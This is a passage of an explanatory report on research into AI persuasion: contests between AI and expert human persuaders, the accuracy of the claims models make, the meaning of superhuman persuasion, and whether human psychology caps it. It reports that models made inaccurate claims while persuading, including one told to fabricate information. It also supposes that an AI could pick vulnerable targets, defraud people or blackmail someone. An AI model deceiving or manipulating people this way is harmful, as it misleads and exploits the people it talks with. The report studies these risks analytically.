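| Share of claims inaccurate | 16.0% | 30.0% |

Multiplying the last two rows gives about one inaccurate claim in an average conversation and nearly seven in a maximally persuasive one.

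The 15.9 pp estimate describes the best combinations of the models and methods the researchers had tried in spring 2025, so it is not an upper limit. It is also fairly imprecise because it is based on only 500 conversations. Later results suggest that effects of about this size no longer require special training. In the contest with experts, commercial models instructed only to use facts had an average effect of about 14 pp compared with a neutral conversation.

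### Whether false claims make AI more persuasive

The link between persuasion and inaccuracy has two possible explanations. False claims may help a model persuade, perhaps because it can invent a statistic that fits its argument exactly. Or they may be a by-product of producing so many claims. A model asked for 25 specific claims may run out of well-known ones and turn to details it is less likely to get right.

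To test this, the researchers told the 405-billion-parameter Llama model to use fabricated information. It was no more persuasive than the same model with the ordinary fact instruction (the estimated difference was −0.73 pp, not statistically significant). Across all the British conditions, making more inaccurate claims also didn't predict greater persuasion once the researchers adjusted for the total number of claims.

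Both results favour the by-product explanation, but the fabrication test was weak. Ordering the model to fabricate increased the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, far less than the differences of 10 to 16 points between instructions in the table above. The order didn't make this model more persuasive, but the test leaves open whether telling many more lies, or choosing them more skilfully, would.

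Imitation training raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points without making models less persuasive. In the contest with experts, some AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate.

Inaccurate claims seem to make a persuader little less persuasive, though. If only accurate claims persuaded people, the number of accurate claims should predict persuasion at least as well as the total number of claims. In the contest with experts, it predicted persuasion less well (R² of 0.75, against 0.89 for the total). The gap could partly be chance, since there were 13 groups and the two counts tend to rise together. But Hackenburg and colleagues also found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

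Participants barely noticed whether their partner's claims were accurate. After the conversation, they rated whether their partner had lied or made things up, and these ratings had almost no correlation with the share of claims that were inaccurate (r = 0.05). Participants' feeling that they had learned a lot was also as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

Errors in the automated fact-checking would weaken the first of these correlations, and a single rating at the end is a crude measure of whether someone doubted a particular statement. People might also be more careful when a decision matters to them or when they have time to look things up. But a false figure about housing costs or prison sentences often sounds as plausible as the true one, and most people can't recognize the error from memory. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that if audiences can't filter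 out false claims, accuracy will depend mainly on the people who train, instruct and oversee the models.

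## Superhuman persuasion and how far current systems meet the definition

On 25 October 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on X that he expected AI "to be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and that this might have some very strange results. The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post, and Lee (2023), in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*, reported it as a warning. Altman didn't specify which humans an AI would have to outperform, or at which tasks.

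The phrase can mean at least four things:

- AI persuades better than the average person.
- AI persuades better than trained experts.
- AI persuades better than every human.
- AI can bring almost anyone to almost any belief or act.

An AI could shift listeners' views by one point more on an agreement scale than any living person could, and still leave most of them with roughly the same views. Outperforming experts at persuasion is therefore very weak evidence that an AI could talk someone into emptying their bank account.

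Informal scales discussed on AI-safety forums add steps in between. One runs from a good car salesman, through the most charismatic leaders in history, to "hypnotic" influence and finally complete control of a person's behaviour. It also includes an AI that is no more persuasive than a charismatic leader but can talk to millions of people at once, adapting to each while pushing them all towards the same goal. Such an AI would have superhuman influence without superhuman skill in any single conversation. Experiments that compare persuaders one conversation at a time can't detect this kind of influence.

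### OpenAI's percentile tests

OpenAI once had a formal threshold close to the strongest of the four claims. Its 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* set risk levels for several dangerous abilities, including persuasion. A model at the "Critical" level could convince "almost anyone" to act on a belief "that goes against their natural interest". The company warned that such a model would be a powerful weapon for controlling countries, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy.

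OpenAI's tests measured something much easier than superhuman persuasion. They used ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Models wrote replies, and human raters judged how persuasive these were compared with replies from Reddit users. The *o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024) expresses the results as a percentile, the probability that a random AI reply is rated more persuasive than a random human one. According to the news article *OpenAI says its models are more persuasive than 82 percent of Reddit*, GPT-3.5 reached the 38th percentile, o1-mini the 77th and o1 the high 80s.

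OpenAI reserved the term "clear superhuman performance" for scores above the 95th percentile, which none of the models on that card reached. That threshold is low for the term, since one human reply in twenty meets it by definition. A chess program that beat 95% of the players at a local club would not be superhuman. A score above the threshold would have shown that raters found the AI's replies more persuasive than most replies from Reddit users who chose to answer, which isn't the same as changing the raters' minds.

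In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Fortune). The company said that the framework covers only risks that meet its definition of severe harm, and that persuasion doesn't. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI instead handles persuasion through its rules for how models should behave, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi accepted that society has to respond to many aspects of persuasion, but argued that OpenAI is still responsible for its own models.

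Altman's stated worry has also changed. In an October 2025 interview on Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, he was more concerned about AI persuading people by accident than about a deliberate takeover. Accidental influence doesn't require unusual skill, because a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people consult could shift opinion by leaning slightly one way in ordinary answers.

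### The contest with expert humans

The contest that Hackenburg and colleagues ran between October 2025 and May 2026 is a much better test than the Reddit ratings, because it measured changes in opinion and set AI against people who had trained, prepared and stood to win money. Across four experiments, the persuaders held 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

The three experiments on attitudes covered ten UK policies, such as keeping the monarchy, returning objects like the Parthenon Marbles and raising the state pension age. An online platform randomly paired each participant with an AI persuader, a human persuader or an AI that chatted about a neutral topic. Nobody told the participants which kind of partner they had. The two sides took turns for two to ten rounds, and a typical persuasive conversation lasted 14 minutes. The AI models had instructions to use plenty of facts.

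The researchers sought out strong human opponents. Over three weeks, 1,154 ordinary people competed in a four-round tournament, and the researchers invited roughly the top tenth to take part as "selected laypeople". The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters voted for the ten issues to suit their strengths. The professional canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations. In every group except the random laypeople, the best persuader won £1,000.

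| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Human effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |

The 95% intervals around all four leads lie above 3 percentage points, so chance is very unlikely to explain them. The AI was ahead on each of the ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. It was significantly ahead in 45 of the 49 participant groups examined, and its lead was a little larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points, compared with 5.4 among those who knew more).

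In the first two experiments, slightly more people dropped out of conversations with humans than with AI, which could have biased the comparison. When Hackenburg and colleagues recalculated AI's lead under unfavourable assumptions about who had dropped out, it shrank but stayed above zero.

This evidence suggests that AI now persuades strangers in text better than the average person does. Random laypeople had little more than a third of the AI's effect. They had less reason to try hard than the other groups, but even tournament winners, who had practice and could win a prize, were much less persuasive than the AI.

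The comparison with experts needs more care, because expertise made surprisingly little difference among the humans. The canvassers did no better than tournament winners with three hours of practice, and the debaters were only about a point ahead of those winners. Perhaps skill matters little in a short typed chat. Or the experts' skills may not suit the task, since competitive debaters practise persuading trained judges rather than the person who disagrees with them, and canvassers work face to face, where they can see how people react and adjust.

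AI has therefore passed the "better than trained experts" threshold for two kinds of expert, in a medium neither normally works in. It has not yet been tested against salespeople, negotiators, therapists, preachers or confidence tricksters. This is still a large change from a few years ago. Hackenburg and colleagues note that an autonomous debating system described in 2021 couldn't match professional debaters.

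### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

The best human chess and Go players improved by studying machines that beat them. To see whether persuaders could do the same, the researchers brought back 43 of the debaters for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The debaters could practise against the AI and read its instructions. They could also review their earlier conversations, see how much each one had persuaded the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point.

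After coaching, the debaters wrote more like the AI. Their messages were 19% longer and made about 50% more factual claims. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 pp, with an interval from −0.5 to +2.5, so the coaching may not have made them more persuasive. Their average effect of 9.7 pp was still the highest of any human group, but it was 4.1 pp below the AI's.

In the same experiment, the researchers also tried the reverse, making the AI more like a person. Debaters in the first experiment had written about 54 words per reply and taken about 95 seconds over each. The AI averaged 294 words and started replying in under a second. The researchers therefore created a version with an average delay of 92 seconds and a target of 51 words per reply.

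When told to write 51 words, some models wrote too much and others too little, so the researchers reset each model's target every day to bring its overall average to 51. If a model had averaged 61 words by the halfway point, for example, its new target would be (51 − 0.5 × 61) ÷ 0.5 = 41 words.

Under these conditions the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The difference was 0.0 pp, with an interval from −1.7 to +1.6. People talked with the slowed AI for about as many turns as with the ordinary one, so shorter conversations don't explain why it was less persuasive.

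People rated the slowed AI's arguments about 12 points weaker than the unslowed AI's and said they had learned about 12 points less. Their ratings of how well they felt understood fell by roughly half as much, and they found the slowed AI more human. So a lack of warmth probably wasn't the main thing holding the debaters back.

The slowed AI persuaded people no better than the coached debaters did, even though it made more than twice as many factual claims in a similar amount of text. People exchanged 6.4 turns with the AI and 4.7 with the debaters, who wrote slightly longer messages. Multiplying turns by words per message gives about 330 words per conversation for the AI and 290 for the debaters. The AI made around 12 factual claims per conversation, while the figures for the debaters imply fewer than five. To match the AI with fewer facts, the debaters must have been doing something else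 well, such as picking claims that mattered or explaining them clearly.

### Whether an advantage of volume counts

One could conclude from the speed test that AI is superhuman at writing quickly but not at persuasion. On this view, AI and humans are equally good advocates, but AI can deliver six times as many words per message.

This is partly right, but it understates the AI's ability. Writing 300 relevant words about the two-child benefit cap in an instant takes knowledge of the subject as well as speed. The debaters had researched the same issues for about 16 hours by the time of the second experiment, and they still couldn't come close to doing it. People judge ability by results in other fields too. Chess programs rely heavily on examining more positions than a person can, and people call them superhuman without requiring them to slow down.

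The full-speed result is the relevant one for judging how much an AI can persuade an audience, because no campaign would add a 92-second delay to its chatbot unless it wanted the chatbot to pass for human. But the source of the advantage matters for predicting what happens next and for deciding where the result applies.

Someone reading at 240 words a minute, a fairly normal speed, needs about eight minutes to read 6.5 replies of 294 words each, which is more than half of a 14-minute conversation. If the AI's advantage comes from the amount of material, it can't grow much within the same conversation, because reading time is becoming the limit. More persuasion would have to come from longer conversations or from better use of each word, and the AI showed no lead over the debaters in its use of each word at human speed.

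The AI's advantage should also shrink in speech. A debater who writes 54 words in 95 seconds produces about 34 words a minute, whereas people talk at about 150. An AI on the telephone couldn't deliver 294 words in a second, because it would have to speak at a pace the listener could follow. Much of the difference in speed would disappear, and a human voice might have advantages of its own.

Hackenburg and colleagues agree that the result for voice and video is uncertain, but they cite some evidence against expecting humans to do much better against AI in those formats. Political messages work only slightly better as video than as text, and adding attentive, non-judgmental listening to video conversations did not make them more persuasive. These findings don't really address how much slow typing handicaps human debaters, which a spoken contest with an AI would test.

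Another missing comparison is between AI and teams of people. Each human persuader worked alone, but a campaign could assign one person to find facts, another to write and a third to read the reply. Such a team would be expensive, but it might well beat a single AI.

### Whether any individual did better than the AI

The averages could hide a few exceptional persuaders, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each persuader's effect separately in the first two experiments. This produced 318 estimates for 275 people, since each coached debater has one from before the coaching and one from after. The highest estimate, for a coached debater, was 9.9 pp, below the AI's average of 13.9 pp.

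This evidence that AI beats every human is weaker than it seems, because each person had few conversations. Random laypeople had about eight each, and even the coached debaters had only 25. Judging from the intervals around the group results, opinions after a conversation typically differ by around 17 points from what the starting opinion would predict. With 25 conversations, the estimate of one person's effect therefore has a margin of error of nearly 7 points.

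To cope with this, the researchers used a statistical method that pulls each person's result towards their group's average, and pulls harder when there is less data. This is sensible, but it limits how exceptional anyone can appear. The best debater's 9.9 pp is only 0.2 pp above the coached group's average of 9.7 pp, so the method attributes nearly all the visible differences between coached debaters to luck. That may be correct, or the method may have hidden one or two people who really were much better than the rest.

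The researchers checked this by repeating the analysis without the adjustment. Three of the 318 estimates then came out significantly above the AI, and the researchers point out that chance alone would produce about 16. But chance would produce that many only if all these people were truly as persuasive as the AI, and most of them clearly weren't. If a typical person were truly worse than the AI by one standard error of their own estimate, chance would produce only one or two such results. Three is not far above that, so there is no good evidence that any of these people was more persuasive than the AI, though the test couldn't rule it out.

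The paper also includes an estimate of how likely a new persuader drawn from each group would be to exceed the AI. The highest chance is 0.09%, for people like the tournament winners. Taken literally, and assuming those winners are typical of the top tenth of the UK's roughly 55 million adults, this implies that about 5,000 adults would be more persuasive than the AI. That number deserves little weight because it depends on the exact shape of the far end of a bell curve. Still, even on the researchers' own figures, outperforming everyone tested does not establish that the AI would outperform every human.

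Current AI systems have therefore not been shown to persuade better than every human, even in short text chats with strangers. For persuasion in general, they seem clearly to fall short of that, because a spouse, doctor or oldest friend can draw on years of trust, and an employer can offer a promotion. Human persuaders lack these advantages in experiments that pair strangers.

### Donations, and opinions months later

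People can change their answer on an agreement scale without giving anything up, so in the fourth experiment the researchers asked participants to donate part of their £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI competed against 18 canvassers whose firm had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023.

The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain in concrete terms what a donation achieves. Its effect of 21.3 pp was more than three times the canvassers' 6.6 pp, a difference of nearly 15 pence per person.

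The June 2026 version of the paper, which Clark (2026) summarized in *Import AI 462*, reported a smaller gap, with the AI leading by 10.8 pp and having nearly three times the canvassers' effect. Most of that lead came from larger gifts. The AI increased the share of people who gave anything by only 6 pp more than the canvassers did.

Afterwards, participants rated how much their partner had used each of seven fundraising techniques, such as stirring their emotions or helping them plan when to give. They rated the AI higher on all seven, although its instructions covered only one. The AI may have used the other six without prompting, but these ratings are poor evidence of what it did, because people who have just been generous after a pleasant conversation may rate their partner highly on everything.

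This experiment shows that AI can change what people do as well as what they say in surveys, but it doesn't show that AI is a better fundraiser than human canvassers. The donors of 2016 to 2023 gave an average of about £36.50 each of their own money, whereas participants in this experiment gave part of a pound they had received minutes earlier. The canvassers also had to make their case by typing.

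The donation experiment had no lasting effect on giving. Attitudes had also mostly returned to where they started by the follow-up five to ten months later, when the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4.

The AI's lead over people therefore shrank from 5.6 percentage points to 1.5. The AI kept 15% of its original effect and the humans kept 5%, but this is weak evidence that AI persuasion lasts longer. If the human effect had faded at the same rate as the AI's, 1.1 percentage points would have remained instead of 0.4, and the follow-up probably wasn't precise enough to distinguish the two. The contest shows that AI is better at changing people's opinions in the short term, but whether it is much better at changing them permanently is an open question.

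### Newer models in the same format

The contest used six models: ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. AI improved greatly at programming and mathematics over the period these models span, so one might expect the newer ones to be far more persuasive.

Newer, more capable models don't seem to be more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues call Claude Opus 4.6 the "consistently best-performing" model. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, lists Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.6 as the strongest persuaders, followed by the models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Differences between companies explain both results at least as well as differences between model generations do. GPT-5.4 is much more capable than ChatGPT-4o but doesn't stand out as a better persuader.

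The average effect for AI as a whole also changed little between experiments. Adding each human group's effect to the AI's lead over it gives about 12.9 pp in the first experiment, 13.8 in the second and 12.8 in the third. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, so it can't have been included when the first experiment opened in October 2025. If newer models were several points more persuasive, the later averages should have been noticeably higher. The researchers likewise report no meaningful variation between the experiments.

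This is only suggestive, because the participants may have changed at the same time as the models. The format may also hide progress. If the amount of text matters most and every recent model can fill the screen in a second, a more capable model has little opportunity to be more persuasive.

Results from shopping are just as unclear. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) includes twelve exploratory comparisons between Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which tried to influence what people bought. Claude Opus 4.5's persuasion rate was 20.3 percentage points higher than GPT-5.2's in one set of conversations and 4.4 points lower in another. None of the twelve differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. But the margin of error on each was about 15 points, so the study could have missed quite large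 differences.

There is no solid evidence that models released in 2026 are more persuasive than those released in 2025 under the same conditions. An experiment could settle the question fairly cheaply by randomly assigning people to five or six generations of one company's models, all in the same month.

### Bringing almost anyone to almost anything

As far as anyone has measured, current systems are nowhere near OpenAI's old "Critical" level. Winning over 48% of initial opponents in the contest was impressive, but a majority were not persuaded, even on policies where they had little personally at stake. With petitions, the most successful strategy added about 24 signatures per 100 people.

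The requests in these experiments were also easy to grant. Someone who is lukewarm about raising the pension age loses nothing by agreeing with a polite and well-informed stranger. Nobody had to act against their own interests, break with their family or give up a belief central to their lives. The participants had all signed up for a paid study and knew the conversation would end after ten rounds at most.

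Ethical rules prevent researchers from directly testing the extreme version of superhuman persuasion, so its absence from experiments is not strong evidence that it's impossible. Still, the results so far don't point towards it. A system that could convince almost anyone should succeed almost every time in easier tests, but the measured effects are around 13 points out of 100.

### What a small lead could do

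Hackenburg and colleagues argue that even a lead of 4 or 5 points over a champion debater could matter a great deal, because many contests go to whoever is slightly more persuasive. A campaign that wins by one vote wins the whole seat, and a charity that is a little better at asking can take donations that would have gone to another.

As a rough example, suppose opinion on a referendum is spread evenly across the scale, so that each point of persuasion carries 1% of listeners over the midpoint, and a campaign talks with a tenth of the voters. About 1.3% of the electorate would change sides with the AI's 12.9 pp effect, and about 0.8% with the debaters' 8.3 pp. That half-point difference would decide only a very close vote. If the conversations took place months before the vote and 1.9 pp of the AI's effect remained, about 0.2% of the electorate would change sides.

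But no campaign could hire enough of these debaters to reach a large electorate. In a country with 40 million voters, 14-minute conversations with a tenth of them would take more than 900,000 hours of a skilled person's time. An AI can hold thousands of conversations at once. The realistic alternative to an AI conversation is usually a leaflet or no contact at all, so AI would change politics even if it only matched an average canvasser, let alone the coached champions that the slowed AI tied with.

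The obstacle is getting people to listen. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the number of people who see a message varies far more than how persuasive each message is, so reach may matter more than persuasiveness. Platforms may also shut out automated accounts. People might start dismissing arguments they know are AI-written, although so far labelling messages as AI-generated hasn't made them less persuasive.

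The effects of more persuasive AI also depend on who can use it. If only governments and large companies can afford the best systems, their influence grows, whereas wide access would give a small charity or a person without a lawyer an advocate they could never have paid for. Clark sees risks both in a free market, which would make advertising far more effective, and in a government monopoly on persuasive AI, which could help an authoritarian regime stay in power.

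Equal access wouldn't remove the problem either. When both sides of a dispute use the same model, the company that built it can decide which positions the model will argue for and which it will refuse. The company could then give either side a lead of a few points, regardless of what each had paid.

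## Whether human minds set a ceiling on persuasion

In the contest with expert humans, AI systems moved opinion by about 13 points, and newer models did no better than older ones. One possible reason is that even the best persuader can move people only so far with words. If so, no AI will ever be able to persuade almost anyone of almost anything, however capable it becomes in other fields. But several other limits would also keep newer models from doing better, and some of them are unrelated to the human mind.

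### Five limits that look alike

The top of the 0–100 scale limits what the questionnaire can measure. Someone who rates her support for keeping the monarchy at 97 can rise by only three points, even if a conversation turns her from a contented supporter into a lifelong campaigner. Researchers can get round this by asking a harder question or recording what she does afterwards. This limit can't explain why average effects aren't larger. If average support starts near 50, even the 15.9 pp estimated for the most persuasive combination of methods in the British experiments covers only about a third of the distance to 100.

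The format also limits persuasion. A persuader writing a 200-word text on the pension age doesn't know what worries the reader. GPT-4.5 changed people's views more in conversation than with a text of that length, so the text's readers could have been persuaded further. A more capable persuader can avoid this limit if it is allowed to choose the format, but otherwise it can only write a better text of the same length.

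People can also read and absorb only so much. The AI's replies in the contest would have taken a typical reader more than half of the conversation to get through, and no amount of skill makes people read faster. Skill can still help a persuader choose what they read. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) defines this choice formally. A persuader has a set of facts and wants the listener's belief in some claim *E* to reach a threshold *p*. The problem is to find a selection *R* from those facts such that

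π(*E* | *R*) ≥ *p*

where π(*E* | *R*) is the probability that the listener gives to *E* after hearing the facts in *R*.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that a new bypass would reduce traffic in her town. Five facts bear on the question, and they multiply her odds by 1.5, 1.3, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.5. If she hears all five, her odds become 0.94 to 1, a probability of 48%. If she hears only the three favourable ones, she reaches 70%. If she has time for just one, the strongest favourable fact takes her to 60% and the weakest to 55%.

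In this example, 70% is a true ceiling, which the available facts and her way of weighing them impose together. A perfect persuader could reach it but not pass it without finding new facts, inventing some or changing how she weighs them. (The example assumes that she doesn't wonder what the persuader has left out.)

Choosing is easy here because the effect of each fact on her doesn't depend on what else she hears. When it does, choosing is harder because the persuader has to compare combinations, and 30 facts can form 142,506 sets of five. A more capable AI might search these much better than a person could, so it could partly overcome the limit on reading time.

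Existing beliefs and interests can also limit persuasion. A landlord may know that a cap on rents would cost him £3,000 a year. A good persuader can correct his mistakes about the policy and answer his objections, but no argument removes the loss. An AI with money could compensate him, and one with access to his secrets could blackmail him. He would then be responding to a payment or a threat, so neither case would show much about how far argument can move people, though some people count both as superhuman persuasion.

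Finally, a campaign's chatbot has no direct effect on a voter who never opens it, however good it is at conversation. Being better at attracting attention might help the campaign reach that voter, but owning an app the voter already uses would help much more.

Human minds could set a ceiling on persuasion only because people can absorb a limited amount or because their beliefs and interests lead them to resist. The other limits come from the questionnaire, the channel or the persuader's access to an audience.

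### The argument for a ceiling

The argument that human minds limit persuasion, and that AI is already close to the limit, has three premises:

1. How far an opinion moves depends on the listener as well as the message.
2. A listener's openness to change by argument is finite.
3. Current AI systems already come close to exhausting it.

It follows that a more capable persuader would add little.

Persuasion clearly depends on the listener as well as the argument. Even a flawless argument won't persuade someone who can't follow it or doesn't care about the subject. Listeners could limit persuasion even if they differed little from one another, because they could all stop responding to better arguments at the same point.

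People's openness to persuasion is almost certainly finite, but we can't infer from this how much of it there is. The premise also implies that openness is fixed, but it may depend on how much time people have, how much they trust the persuader and who they think they are talking to.

So the argument depends mostly on whether current systems are close to the limit. Some sceptics think they are, because they believe persuasion is like noughts and crosses, where extra skill soon stops helping. A bright child can learn to play it perfectly, and a supercomputer can do no better. Chess also has a finite number of positions, yet the best programs easily beat the best humans. Persuasion could resemble either game, even if it has a limit.

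Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion applies only to persuasion through argument. A more capable AI could still gain influence by reaching more people, earning their trust over months or finding those who are easiest to persuade.

### Advertising experiments

Political advertising offers some of the best evidence that persuasive effects stay small whatever the persuader tries. In *The small effects of political advertising are small*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested 49 professionally made ads from the 2016 US presidential campaign in 59 experiments with 34,000 people, over 29 weeks between March and election day. Each week, they showed people one or two campaign ads, or a car insurance ad as a control.

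On average, an ad moved ratings of the candidate it was about by 0.049 points on a 1-to-5 scale in the direction its makers wanted, or about 1.2% of the scale's range. Voting intention moved by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

A small average effect could hide large ones that occur only when the right message reaches the right person. Coppock and colleagues looked for these by comparing attack ads with promotional ones, candidates' ads with those from outside groups, and battleground states with the rest. They also compared Democrats, Republicans and independents. They found no large difference in any of these comparisons.

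The effects weren't completely uniform, though. One of four statistical tests found more variation than chance would produce (P = 0.0002). That test covered candidate ratings, with the audience split by party and type of state. *Errata*, a later list of corrections to the paper, leaves that P value unchanged but corrects the equivalent one for voting intention from 0.96 to 0.0961. The corrected result is still not significant, but it is much weaker support for the idea that everyone responds alike.

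Some ads also seem to have worked much better than others. The estimated standard deviation across experiments was 0.07 points, larger than the average effect. An ad two standard deviations above the average would move ratings by about 0.19 points, nearly four times as far as a typical one. But this is still only about 5% of the scale, so the researchers have good grounds for saying the ads had no large effects.

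These results don't seem to support a ceiling set by the listener, because other forms of persuasion appear to move the same people further. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues before the 2024 election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points on a 100-point scale, about three times the effect of the average 2016 ad. The comparison is rough because the candidates and audiences were different, but *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) also describes the study as finding conversations more effective than traditional video ads. Ads probably have small effects mainly because a short video adds little to what people have already heard about a presidential candidate.

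### Theories of psychological limits

Hackenburg and colleagues write that influential theories of communication suggest "hard psychological limits to human persuadability", which may restrict further gains in AI persuasion if the theories are right. They don't estimate how high such limits would be. *Chatbots can influence political views new study finds*, an account from the London School of Economics, where one of the lead researchers works, makes the claim more strongly, calling the limits "probable" and saying people are likely to go only so far in what they believe.

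The researchers mostly cite works by the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber for this, who argue that people are much less gullible than is commonly thought. They say people check what others tell them against their existing beliefs and how far they trust the speaker, which Sperber, Mercier and several colleagues called "epistemic vigilance". This would help explain why so much propaganda and advertising has so little effect.

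Vigilance doesn't clearly imply a low ceiling for AI persuasion, however. Hackenburg and colleagues cite two of the same books, *Not Born Yesterday* and *The Enigma of Reason*, for the prediction that conversation is an especially persuasive format. The two ideas are compatible because someone who checks reasons will reject bad ones and accept good ones, and in a conversation the persuader can keep offering reasons until one is accepted. Vigilance therefore limits how persuasive a poor argument can be, but a persuader with better arguments, or arguments that merely look better, would still be more persuasive.

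Theories of politically motivated reasoning suggest a firmer barrier, because they hold that people protect opinions tied to their political identity and so respond little to contrary evidence. But Hackenburg and colleagues point to large experiments with human-written messages in which new information moved people in the direction it supported, largely regardless of their starting beliefs or demographics. If this holds generally, people's politics affect their starting opinions much more than how far new information moves them.

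The same research also suggests that a persuader might run out of new facts while the listener is still willing to change their mind. Voters are easier to persuade with information about candidates they know less about, so an argument probably loses force once people have heard it. An AI could get further than a person before running out, because it knows far more facts than any listener has heard. It would have little new to say only on the most familiar subjects.

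### Human persuaders and fading effects

Debating champions and professional canvassers did little or no better in the contest than ordinary people who had practised. We'd expect this if persuaders soon reached a limit on how far listeners would change their minds, beyond which more skill made no difference.

The AI moved the same kind of listeners much further than any human group did, so anyone who had inferred a ceiling from the human results alone would have placed it too low. The AI lost its lead when the researchers held it to human speed and message length, so much of what had held the humans back was probably their typing. The same mistake would be easy to make with AI, because similar results from six models could mean that listeners had reached their limit, or only that every model had filled the available reading time.

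The fading of the AI's persuasive effect is stronger evidence that something in people's minds or lives resists change. After several months, less than 2 percentage points of the effect remained. By then, people had returned to the friends, news sources and habits that had shaped their opinions.

If effects fade between conversations, there is also a limit to what repeated conversations can achieve. Suppose each conversation adds *e* points, and a share *r* of the accumulated effect remains when the next one begins. Immediately after each new conversation, the total effect is then closer to

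*e* / (1 − *r*)

If each conversation adds 9 percentage points and 40% of the effect remains after a month, roughly as the British researchers found for GPT-4o, monthly conversations would raise the effect from 9 points to 12.6 and then 14.0, and it would level off at 15.

The level at which the effect of repeated conversations stops growing depends heavily on how often they take place. If effects fade at a steady rate and 40% of an effect remains after a month, about 80% remains after a week, and the effect of weekly conversations would level off at about 45 points. That estimate is too high, because it assumes that the twentieth conversation adds as much as the first and that people don't forget faster early on. But the fading of a single conversation's effect doesn't set a ceiling on persuasion, because a persuader that people consulted every week could offset much of that loss.

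### Cult leaders and confidence tricksters

Cult leaders have persuaded followers to abandon their families and hand over their savings, and con artists have emptied the bank accounts of people who thought they were careful. These changes are far larger than 13 points on an agreement scale, so for at least some people, current effects can't be close to the limit.

The usual reply is that such persuaders succeed by finding susceptible people. A fraudster who sends a million emails and deceives 100 people has persuaded 0.01% of the people he wrote to, but news reports describe those 100. Cult recruits are often lonely or already looking for a new life. Hypnotists work with volunteers, and much of a car salesman's success comes from meeting people who want a car. In this view, large effects show how much people vary in susceptibility, and a persuader given random listeners would achieve far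 less.

This is a good reason not to expect such effects on the average person. It also means that no single low ceiling applies to everyone, since some people, in some circumstances, can change enormously.

An AI could also be very good at selecting targets. It could start a million conversations at little cost, drop the people who resisted and spend months on the rest. A few thousand people might lose their savings even if the average effect across everyone it contacted was too small for an experiment to detect. Experiments that assign listeners at random don't measure this ability.

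The examples are weaker evidence of what a text conversation alone can do. Cult leaders usually control where followers live and whom they meet, and a trickster may spend weeks building a false friendship. An AI might be able to build such a friendship, but it would have more trouble isolating someone from other people.

### Combining many persuaders' methods

Most people may be susceptible to some preacher, politician or salesman, though none of them succeeds with everyone. An AI that had learned all their methods could use whichever one suited the listener, and so might outperform every human persuader without inventing a new method.

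How much this would help depends on whether different methods work on different people. Suppose there are ten methods and each works on 10% of listeners:

| Who is susceptible to each method | Share persuadable by at least one |
|---|---|
| The same 10% every time | 10% |
| A random 10%, independent of the other methods | 65% |
| A different 10% every time | 100% |

To reach the higher figures, the AI would also have to work out which method suits each person, or try several without losing the listener's trust.

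For political opinions, the evidence suggests that people respond to messages in fairly similar ways. Hackenburg and colleagues interpret the small gains from personalization as support for theories of this kind. When AI asked people to sign petitions, letting it choose freely among strategies added 2.5 points to the result of the best single strategy. That gain is useful, but it doesn't suggest that a majority would sign if AI found the right approach for each person.

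These experiments covered a narrow range of methods. They didn't include months of friendship or sustained deception, which cult leaders and tricksters rely on but researchers can't ethically use on participants. The case for combining methods therefore remains plausible for these untested methods, though there is also the least evidence about them.

### Arguing back less against an AI

People may resist an AI less than they would resist a person making the same case. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments on everyday opinions, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or evening. Tomaino and his colleague told some participants that they were talking with an AI and others that they were talking with another participant. In both cases, a language model wrote the replies and argued against the participant's initial view.

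People who thought they were talking with an AI argued back less and were more persuaded. Tomaino traces this to a belief that AI can't change its mind, so people saw little point in arguing and did less to defend their own view. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than humans, and many explained that it had no real opinions or that its position was hard-coded.

If this is right, a person's resistance to persuasion depends partly on who is trying to persuade them. The same person may defend an opinion against a neighbour but give it up when talking to a chatbot. The contest with experts may even have understated how persuasive an AI can be when people know it is an AI, because the researchers hadn't told participants whether their partner was human.

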